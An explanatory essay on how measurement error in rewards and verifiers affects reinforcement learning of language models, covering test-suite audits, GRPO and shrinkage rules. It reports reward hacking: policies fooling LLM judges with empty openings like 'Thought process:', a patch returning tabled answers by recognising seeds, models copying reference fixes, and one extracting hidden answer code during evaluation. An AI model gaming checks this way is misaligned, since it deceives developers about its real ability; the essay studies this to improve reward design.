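# Optimising Against Noisy Measurements: How Measurement Error in the Reward Should Shape the Reward Rule

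## The true objective, the measured reward and the error between them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score measures something the designers care about, but with some error. For example, a language model learning to write programs might earn a reward whenever a program passes a handful of automatic tests. Some wrong programs will pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows one that ChatGPT wrote for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The program sorts them but then converts the result to a set, a data type that does not keep order. It passes every HumanEval test for the task but fails an extra test with the list 6, 8, 1. HumanEval has 9.6 tests per task on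 average. Expanding the suite to about 764 tests per task lowered the measured success rates of 26 models by up to 19 to 29 per cent, depending on how many attempts each model had.

The *true objective*, V, is the quantity the designers want increased, which training cannot observe directly. In the example it is whether the program does what the task asks. The *measured reward*, U, is the number training actually uses: whether the program passes the tests. The *measurement error*, X, is the difference between them, so that

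$$U = V + X.$$

With pass-or-fail scoring, X is 0 when the tests are right, +1 when they accept a wrong program (a false positive) and −1 when they reject a correct one (a false negative). Both errors are common in real training data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software bugs for training coding agents. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26 per cent were wrong and another 37 per cent remained undetermined. In 55 per cent of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, at least one test rejected correct fixes. One such test calls a private method that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that works some other way fails.

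A *feedback rule* is the function that turns measurements into a reward, an update or a corrective action. Different rules can use the same test results. One rule gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Another, the pass-rate reward studied in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), gives the share of tests passed, so a program that fails one test in ten gets 0.9 instead of 0. Designers can often change the rule more easily than they can remove the error, so it matters how the size and kind of X should shape the rule.

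### How errors differ

A tired examiner may give one script a mark too many and the next a mark too few. This is *random error*, which, given the true value, does not depend on any feature of the response. An examiner who gives extra marks for neat handwriting makes a *systematic error*, which depends on a feature of the response that pupils can learn to produce. Language models that judge answers also make systematic errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which such judges had false positive rates of 35 to 66.8 per cent when the answer opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step". A *policy* (the system in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) can learn to write that opening, but it cannot learn to exploit random error in this way because no such feature affects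 it.

Errors also differ in whether they recur when the same response is scored again. *Resampled error* varies from one measurement to the next, so averaging several measurements shrinks it. If a quizmaster in a noisy room mishears a right answer, the mistake will probably disappear when the contestant repeats it. *Persistent error* returns each time the same response is scored, as it does when the quizmaster's card has a misprint. Test suites produce persistent error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with an average of 3.1 tests each, where a wrong program that passes once passes every time. Persistent error need not be systematic. Misprints may fall on quiz cards without any pattern, and a contestant gains from one only by giving that particular answer to that particular question, whereas a systematic error such as a grader's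 preference for neat handwriting raises the mark on every neatly written paper.

The last distinction is whether the error changes as the policy changes. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams heavy does so whatever is put on it, but when teachers start to drill past papers, exam scores rise faster than knowledge, and more drilling widens the gap. In language model training, the tests usually stay the same, but the error still grows if the policy moves towards responses that the tests score less accurately. A false positive rate measured before training may therefore not hold afterwards.

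Whether the error grows during training has to be measured. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP's tests for 400 steps and checked the rewarded programs against a larger suite of about 105 tests per task. The share that failed the larger suite was 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, with no detectable trend. The larger suite is also an imperfect substitute for V, and an audit confirmed real bugs in just under half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it. Small models on short tasks have few ways to cheat, so the result may not carry over to agents with tools. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes between false positives that arise passively from gaps in the tests and those that an agent actively causes, for instance by retrieving the reference solution from the internet. It classes the active kind as *reward hacking*,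 a term that covers any way of raising the measured reward that leaves the true objective unchanged or lowers it.

### Reward models and verifiers

Rewards for language models come from two main sources. The first is a *reward model*, a network that learns from human or AI judgements to predict how good a response is. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to score responses so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely annotators are to choose the higher-scoring response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as estimating a hidden quantity from noisy comparisons. Comparisons can establish only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

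A *verifier* is a program or model that marks a response right or wrong. It may check the final answer to a mathematics problem against a key, or run tests on a program. Verifiers that follow fixed rules tend to err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 where the key has 1/3. In one mathematics data set that Cai and colleagues cite, over 38 per cent of the responses that a rule-based verifier marked wrong were right.

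*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used both sources for its reasoning model. Rule-based verifiers scored mathematics, code and logic. DeepSeek did not use reward models for those tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and used them only for general helpfulness and harmlessness. For the helpfulness data, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of responses four times, and DeepSeek averaged the judgements, which reduces resampled error. Averaging does not remove a steady bias towards long answers, so DeepSeek also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the data set. It randomised the order of responses to counter the bias towards whichever comes first. DeepSeek still used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that more steps could lead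 to reward hacking.

### One training step

Many current systems learn through an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses; DeepSeek used 16. The reward model or verifier gives each response a measured reward. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for response i by group normalisation:

$$A_i = \frac{U_i - \mathrm{mean}(U_1,\dots,U_G)}{\mathrm{std}(U_1,\dots,U_G)}.$$

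The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the policy.

Suppose two of eight programs pass their tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If one of the two passing programs is wrong, the update reinforces it as strongly as the correct one. If only one program passes and it is wrong, its advantage is 2.65 and the update reinforces no correct program. Across three model families, Zhang found that in 12 to 14 per cent of groups with at least one passing program, every pass was a false positive.

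Since the formula subtracts the group's mean, an error that adds the same amount to every response's reward cancels out, and only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt matter. If all rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and the denominator are both zero and the group provides no training signal. In Zhang and colleagues' three GRPO runs on original SWE-Gym tasks, rewards differed within about 62 per cent of the groups.

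Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies advantages in low-variance groups. A passing program has an advantage of 1 when half of eight programs pass, but 2.65 when it is the only one that passes, so one false positive moves the policy much more on a hard task than on one of medium difficulty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this amplification among GRPO's distortions and notes that some variants drop the division, which makes their gradients noisier.

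Most accounts of the method add a *KL penalty*, a cost on the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,U(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that the reference policy would seldom give. The coefficient β sets the price. The reason for paying it, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, is that a policy free to drift can exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model instead of getting better. In older methods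 the penalty comes off the reward itself. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, and the group normalisation therefore leaves it alone.

In practice the penalty is often weak or absent. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent movement rather than total distance from the starting policy. *AgentMath* (2025), which describes training a mathematics agent, omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and Zhang's runs also had none. Without the penalty, no explicit term keeps the policy near the kinds of responses on which people have checked the reward.

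### When a proxy is hackable

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and its proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Write J_U(π) for the expected measured reward of policy π, and J_V(π) for its expected true value. U is *hackable* with respect to V, over a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

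$$J_U(\pi) < J_U(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no cleaning plan scores higher than one the owner prefers. So an incomplete proxy can be safe if what it omits never outweighs what it includes.

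That safety depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose randomly between actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. By this standard nearly every measured reward in use is hackable, and the definition does not distinguish a slightly flawed test suite from a useless one. It covers any pair of policies, whether or not training would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative, and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation.

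*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a narrower definition, which starts from a reference policy under which proxy and true reward are correlated. It calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. In the notation above, the condition is J_V(π*_U) < J_V(π_ref), where π*_U is the policy that maximises J_U. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two. It is also closer to developers' practical worry that training will leave the model worse than it was.

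### A running example

One numerical example will serve for the calculations that follow. The true value V of a response follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The error X is normal too, with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of V. The variance of U is then 4 + 1 = 5. The *reliability* of the measured reward, λ, is the share of its variance that comes from the true objective:

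$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

The correlation between U and V is the square root of λ, about 0.89. This measurement is well behaved compared with the test suites above. It also requires the error to be independent of the true value, which pass-or-fail scoring rules out because a correct program can never have an error of +1 and an incorrect program can never have an error of −1. For verifiers, the false positive and false negative rates replace λ.

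Whether U is hackable in Skalse's sense depends on whether X is resampled or persistent, which the two variances do not determine. If X is resampled, the expected measured reward of every response equals its true value, so U ranks all policies as V does and is not hackable, however noisy a single reading is. If X is persistent, some responses carry a lasting bonus and outrank better ones, so U is hackable even though λ is the same.

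λ depends on how much the responses vary in quality, not only on the measuring instrument. If training makes the responses more even in quality, so that the variance of V falls from 4 to 1 while the variance of X stays at 1, λ drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and half the remaining variance in the measured reward is error.

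## Measuring the error, before and during training

Designers can estimate the error in a reward by checking a sample of responses with a more accurate measure that is too slow or expensive to use throughout training. For programs, this might be a much larger test suite or a panel of engineers, and for mathematics, a person who reads each answer in full. The check gives two error rates for a verifier, or a reliability for a graded score.

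### Drawing and judging the sample

The sample should come from the policy about to be trained, answering the training prompts, because error rates depend on which model wrote the responses and how hard the problems are. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a verifier without a reference answer caught 68 per cent of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17 per cent from a strong one. It also rejected 49 per cent of the right responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 per cent for the easiest quarter.

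The better measure then marks each response right or wrong. Anyone who applies it should not see the verifier's verdict, which could sway them. The better measure needs checking too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write extra tests for flawed coding tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the *gold patch*, the reference fix for the task.

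Zhang and colleagues guarded against such mistakes in their SWE-Gym audit by running code. When either of two language models suspected that a test would reject correct fixes, coding agents wrote a fix that followed the bug report but differed from the gold patch in the suspect detail. The test counted as flawed only if it rejected such a fix. Of the 1,091 tasks with a flawed test, both models upheld the verdict on 963, and only one did on the other 128. Running the test shows whether it rejects the fix, but deciding whether the fix is correct still takes judgement.

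Suppose the sample contains 100 right responses, of which the verifier accepts 70, and 100 wrong ones, of which it accepts 10. The false negative rate is 0.3 and the false positive rate 0.1. *Youden's J* combines them into one number:

$$J = 1 - 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.6.$$

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. Its standard error here is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}+\frac{0.1\times0.9}{100}}\approx 0.055,$$

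which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.49 to 0.71. Narrowing that to 0.05 on either side would take about 460 responses of each kind. The separate rates are just as uncertain: by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, the false negative rate lies between 22 and 40 per cent and the false positive rate between 6 and 17 per cent.

These intervals assume independent responses, but responses to the same prompt are usually correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based verifier's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. With that correlation, eight responses carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so it is better to use many prompts with one or two responses each.

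### Splitting the errors by feature

An average error rate can hide a systematic error. Suppose that 20 of the 100 wrong responses open with a stock phrase and that the verifier accepts 8 of them, but only 2 of the other 80. The false positive rate is then 40 per cent with the phrase and 2.5 per cent without it. A policy that learns to open every response this way raises the overall rate from 10 to 40 per cent, and J falls from 0.6 to 0.3 even though the verifier has not changed. An auditor who tries enough features will find some differences by chance, and so needs to confirm any suspicious difference on a fresh sample.

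Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a feature when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the language model that judged them against a reference answer kept accepting them. The researchers then gave ten stock responses, some just a punctuation mark or a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of reasoning problems. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive and this part of an audit needs no second measure.

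An audit of a judge has to try many answers with no content, because a judge that rejects one may accept another. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as correct in up to 35 per cent of cases. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a blank space in 66.8 per cent of cases on a set of mathematics problems. Cai and colleagues wrongly attribute both figures to answers that open with "Let's solve this problem step by step". On a set of questions from many subjects, GPT-4o accepted that sentence 23.8 per cent of the time, while General-Verifier accepted it only 0.1 per cent of the time but accepted a blank space 26.7 per cent of the time.

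### How often an accepted response is right

Even a low false positive rate can leave most rewarded responses wrong if right responses are rare. Take the verifier from the example and 1,000 responses, of which 5 per cent are right. It accepts 35 of the 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Of the 130 accepted responses, only 27 per cent are right. The same verifier looks quite different on easier prompts:

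| Right responses in the sample | Right among accepted | Right among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 57% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% |
| 5% | 27% | 2% |

Passes on hard prompts are therefore the least trustworthy, and group normalisation also gives a lone pass its largest advantage on these prompts. The 27 per cent share is uncertain. It would be about 40 per cent if the false positive rate were 6 per cent, the low end of its interval, and about 17 per cent if the rate were 17 per cent, the high end.

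An audit also needs a large sample when right answers are rare. If 5 per cent of responses are right, a random sample needs about 2,000 responses to include 100 right ones. Auditors can instead sample accepted and rejected responses separately and weight the results by how common each verdict is. Suppose the verifier accepts 13 per cent of responses, and auditors find 27 right ones among 100 accepted and 2 among 100 rejected. Right responses that the verifier rejected then make up 0.87 × 0.02 = 1.7 per cent of the total, and those it accepted make up 0.13 × 0.27 = 3.5 per cent, so the false negative rate is about 33 per cent. But the interval for 2 in 100 is 0.6 to 7 per cent, and this uncertainty alone gives a false negative rate anywhere from 12 to 63 per cent, so most of the extra effort should go into auditing rejected responses.

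The last column of the table also helps in interpreting the audit of rejected mathematics answers that Cai and colleagues cite. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected despite an answer in the required format, and had two language models mark them again. Both models judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5 per cent, to be right, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The verifier usually rejected correct answers because of words in the answer or the key, or differences in formatting or notation.

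The 38.5 per cent is the share of the verifier's rejected responses that were right. It is not a false negative rate, because calculating that rate also requires the number of right responses that the verifier accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based verifiers accept on average 86 to 93 per cent of right answers in mathematics, a false negative rate of 7 to 14 per cent, and make almost no false positives. The two results are compatible, since a verifier with a false negative rate of 10 per cent and no false positives would produce the 38.5 per cent if about 86 per cent of the responses were right.

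### Estimating reliability from repeated ratings

Graded scores have no false positives to count, but repeated ratings can show how much of their variance is error. Suppose two raters score the same responses and their errors are independent of each other and of the true value. Their scores then have only V in common, so the covariance between the scores is Var(V) and their correlation is λ, which is 0.8 in the running example. With k ratings of every response, let M_W be the average variance among ratings of the same response and M_B be k times the variance of the responses' mean scores. The estimate is

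$$\hat\lambda=\frac{M_B-M_W}{M_B+(k-1)M_W}.$$

With two ratings each, the example gives M_W = 1 and M_B = 2 × 4.5 = 9 on average, and (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) is again 0.8.

GRPO subtracts each group's mean, so the relevant reliability for training is that among responses to the same prompt. If 3 of the 4 units of variance in V come from some prompts being easier than others, only 1 unit remains within a prompt, and the reliability there is 0.5. Pooling over all prompts would overstate it.

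Agreement between raters overstates λ if they share a bias. Suppose that 0.6 of the error variance comes from a shared preference for long answers that is uncorrelated with the true value, and the other 0.4 comes from independent slips. The shared preference adds to the covariance between the raters' scores, so their correlation rises to (4 + 0.6)/5 = 0.92 while the reliability is still 0.8. In the extreme case, an automatic judge that always gives the same response the same score shows perfect agreement between repeated scorings, however bad the scores are.

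Using several models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models counted for only about two independent votes. A correlation of about 0.44 between the errors of every pair of judges would produce this result. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting did not reliably protect against the stock responses they tested.

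Judges can also agree on ordinary responses but differ on the ones a policy might exploit. Zhao and colleagues retrained a small judge on 20,000 extra examples of empty opening sentences marked as wrong. The retrained judge and an older one, Multi-sub RM, each agreed with GPT-4o at a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But on one problem set, the older judge accepted the empty opening "Thought process:" 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for the retrained judge.

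A more expensive measure W can give the right λ, even if it is noisy, as long as its errors are unrelated to U's errors and to the true value V. The covariance of U and W is then Var(V), and dividing it by Var(U) gives λ. In the example with the shared liking for length, a W without that bias gives 4/5 = 0.8, the correct value.

### Audits of coding tests

Published error rates for coding tests vary widely, largely because the auditors chose tasks differently and counted different things. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests that check a proposed fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had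 serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the name of a helper function.

That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a problem whose tests reject correct fixes is more likely to stay unsolved and so to enter the sample. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16 per cent of the benchmark.

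OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, identified 249, or 34.1 per cent. The two reviews differed most over tests too thin to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1 per cent. Thin tests cause false positives, which are easy to overlook because nothing visibly fails. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

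Rajan looked for false positives by attacking the tests. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, he gave a language model part of the gold patch and had it try to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch for 14 tasks, or 28.6 per cent. The first version of Rajan's paper reported that rate, and Zhang and Gupta and Joshi cite results from that version. Rajan later compared the patches' behaviour with the gold patch's and found that on three tasks the model had written the correct fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4 per cent.

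A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the rate to 57.8 per cent when it could see the gold patch. When it could not, which is closer to a policy's position in training, the rate was 32.0 per cent. A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may still be a valid fix. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates with the gold patch in view are 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. The tasks came from only two of the benchmark's twelve code repositories.

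These are shares of tasks that some attacker can exploit, and a policy may never find the exploits. Rajan's audit of training data comes closer to what policies are rewarded for. It covers work by coding agents that developers kept for training because the final patch passed the tests. Among 873 such patches that were not identical to the reference fix, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from it on an input from the bug report. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these patches recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. Two more language-model reviews largely agreed, but all the reviewers came from one model family and no person labelled the cases, so a shared bias could have affected the figure.

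Repairing the tests only partly helps. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks for the second version of SWE-Bench Pro. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and found 23 that still accepted a wrong patch.

### Watching the error during training

During training, designers can see the pass rate but not the share of responses that are right. The two are linked by

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{false positive rate} + J\times\text{share right}.$$

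With the verifier from the example, a pass rate of 13 per cent means that 5 per cent of responses are right. If the pass rate then climbs to 40 per cent and the error rates stay the same, half the responses are now right. But the policy may have learned only how to trigger false positives, in which case 5 per cent are still right and the false positive rate has risen from 10 to 38 per cent. Distinguishing these cases requires a new check against the better measure, for which 100 random responses are plenty.

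That check has to use a different measure as well as new prompts, because a policy that has learned to fool a verifier will probably fool it on new prompts too. Gupta and Joshi describe an example from Helff and colleagues, who trained models to infer logical rules. The checker tested only the labels a rule predicts, so models could list the labels without finding the rule. From about step 250 the true reward stalled while the measured reward kept rising, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. In another run from the survey, the reward came from the policy's own majority answer. The share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the measured reward rose throughout.

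A gap between the two measures is less worrying if it does not widen. Zhang trained otherwise identical models, using either MBPP's original tests or the larger suite to compute the reward. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But when Zhang used the larger suite to score both models on new tasks, both had improved and they were only 0.20 points apart. Zhang's audit before training also predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs.

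Developers should repeat the audit as training proceeds and plot the better measure beside the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Cai and colleagues estimate false negatives continuously by sending some rejected responses to a second verifier. A developer who uses the better measure to pick the best of many checkpoints needs fresh data to score the one chosen, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

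### Deciding what counts as success

Some errors depend on what the designers count as a correct response. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The copied patches were correct as code, so whether they are false positives depends on whether V is a working fix or the ability to write one.

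The choice can largely determine the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

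Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the model's time horizon under three scoring rules. It was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success, which is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable readings. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. If a policy cheats this often, designers have to decide how to score cheating before they can estimate an error rate.

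## How strongly a rule should respond to a noisy reading

Once an audit has shown how noisy a measurement is, the designer has to decide how strongly to act on each reading. Engineers and economists studied this choice long before anyone trained language models. Their simplest case is a heating system controlled by a thermometer.

Suppose a room is V degrees colder than its owner wants. The thermometer reads z = V + X, and the system then raises the temperature by a degrees, or lowers it if a is negative. The loss is the square of the gap that remains, (V − a)². V and the error X are distributed as in the running example, with variances of 4 and 1. If the system follows a rule a = gz, where g is the strength of the response, the expected loss is

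$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V-gz)^2\big]=(1-g)^2\times 4+g^2\times 1.$$

The first term is the part of the true gap that the system leaves uncorrected. The second is the thermometer's error, which the system passes on to the room. A stronger response reduces the first and increases the second. Their sum is smallest at g = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which is the reliability λ. The expected loss is then 0.8, compared with 1 if the system responds in full and 4 if it does nothing.

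Pulling a reading towards the average like this is called *shrinkage*. A reading of 3 could come from a room that is 3 degrees too cold, or from one that is 2 degrees too cold with a thermometer that is off by a degree. Small gaps are more common than large ones, so the second explanation gets extra weight, and the best estimate of V is λz = 2.4. The remaining loss of 0.8 is the variance of V around this estimate, (1 − λ) × 4.

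Responding to a reading is better than not responding only if g is less than 2λ. When λ is below 0.5, a system that takes every reading at face value (g = 1) therefore has a higher expected loss than one that never responds. If V had a variance of 1 instead of 4, λ would be 0.5, and the expected loss would be 1 for a full response, 1 for no response and 0.5 for a half-strength response. These figures depend only on the variances. The rule λz is the best straight-line rule whatever the distributions, and the best possible rule if they are normal. If they are not normal, a curved rule may do better.

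### Certainty equivalence

The best action is a = V with a perfect thermometer and a = λz, the best estimate of V, with the noisy one. In both cases the system closes the whole expected gap. The noise weakens the response to the reading but not the response to the estimate. This is *certainty equivalence*, which means finding the best rule for someone who can observe the true state, then applying it to the best estimate as if that estimate were exact. The noise still raises the expected loss from 0 to 0.8.

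The principle also covers systems that run for many steps if they are linear and the loss is quadratic. The Kalman filter then computes the estimate and updates it with each new reading. One team can therefore work on estimating the state while another works on choosing the response.

Outside the linear-quadratic case, the split can be suboptimal. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, prove that if the costs and the dynamics vary smoothly with the state, the extra cost of treating the estimate as exact has an upper bound that shrinks as the worst-case estimation error does. They also describe a case in which the approach fails, where an agent can pay to learn the true state before acting. A certainty-equivalent policy never pays, because it already treats its estimate as the truth, so a policy that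 sometimes buys the information may do better. By the same logic, a developer who treated every reward estimate as exact would never pay for an audit.

### When the effect of the action is uncertain

Certainty equivalence also assumes that the designer knows what the action will do. Suppose instead that a setting of a changes the temperature by θa. The effect θ averages 1 but has a variance of 0.25, perhaps because people open windows, and it is independent of V and of the reading. Write v̂ for the best estimate λz. The expected loss after a given reading is

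$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V-\theta a)^2\mid z\big]=0.8+(\hat v-a)^2+0.25\,a^2.$$

The last term is new. A large action now adds uncertainty of its own, so it pays to stop short of closing the expected gap. The best action is a = v̂/1.25 = 0.8v̂ (this 0.8 equals λ only by coincidence). After a reading of 3, the estimate is 2.4 and the best action 1.92. Averaged over all readings, the loss is 1.44, compared with 1.6 for a system that ignores the uncertainty about θ. For an effect with mean μ and variance τ², the rule is

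$$a=\frac{\mu\,\hat v}{\mu^2+\tau^2}.$$

Economists associate this kind of caution with William Brainard, who described it in 1967. But Swanson (2000), in *On Signal Extraction and Non-Certainty-Equivalence in Optimal Monetary Policy Rules*, points out that when several effects are uncertain at once, the best response may become weaker or stronger, and that the adjustment was small in several simulations of monetary policy.

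Brainard's calculation takes the mean and variance of θ as given, whereas in practice someone has to estimate the effect from data. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, ask how well different rules perform when the estimate is noisy. In their simplest case the policymaker wants θa to equal 1 and has an estimate θ̂ with standard error σ. The usual practice is to treat the estimate as exact and set a = 1/θ̂, which they call the plug-in rule. Their cautious rule is

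$$a=\frac{\hat\theta}{\hat\theta^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This is Brainard's formula with θ̂ as the mean and σ² as the variance. They trace it back to work by Fisher in 1962. With a standard error of 0.5, the two rules give these actions:

| Estimated effect | Plug-in action | Cautious action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.38 |

The rules nearly agree when the estimate is large relative to its standard error. When the estimate is close to zero, the plug-in rule produces a very large action in response to what may be pure noise, while the cautious action never exceeds 1/(2σ), which is 1 here. In this one-target case, the plug-in rule's expected loss is infinite unless the true effect is zero. If the true effect equals the standard error, the plug-in rule does worse than doing nothing 31 per cent of the time.

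Most policies have more than one target. An interest rate affects both unemployment and inflation, and it may improve one only by worsening the other. In the least favourable case, where the harm cancels the benefit, every action makes things worse on balance. A policymaker who wants the best guarantee against the worst case should therefore do nothing, whatever the data. But doing nothing forgoes all the benefit the data could have brought in better cases. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the cautious rule as a compromise. With one policy instrument and normally distributed errors, its expected loss is at most 10.4 per cent above that of doing nothing, and far below it where the instrument works well. The 10.4 per cent figure relies partly on a numerical search; the bound they prove by analysis alone is 16.9 per cent.

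They applied the rule to American interest rates, using 90 sets of forecasts made between 1980 and 2022. Each set gave 40 targets: inflation and unemployment in each of 20 quarters. The cautious rule called for noticeably smaller actions than the plug-in rule, but on most dates it still called for some action. In simulations based on this application, it did almost as well as the plug-in rule when the estimates were strong, and its worst losses were much smaller.

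Bias is a more serious problem for these rules than random error. If the noise in θ̂ doubles, the worst-case loss stays the same, because the cautious rule allows for σ. But if θ̂ might also be even slightly biased, doing nothing again becomes the only rule with the best worst case, even with a single target. The standard error does not measure bias, so a rule that relies on it cannot correctly allow for bias. The researchers therefore advise policymakers to choose a noisy but unbiased estimator over a precise one with moderate bias. The usual criterion, mean squared error, can favour the biased one.

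### Simple rules and raw data

Certainty equivalence also fails when the rule leaves out relevant information. Central banks provide the best-studied example. The *Taylor rule*, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, sets the interest rate from inflation and the *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without overheating. Taylor's weights were 1.5 on inflation and 0.5 on the output gap. Nobody can observe the output gap directly, because what the economy could produce has to be estimated.

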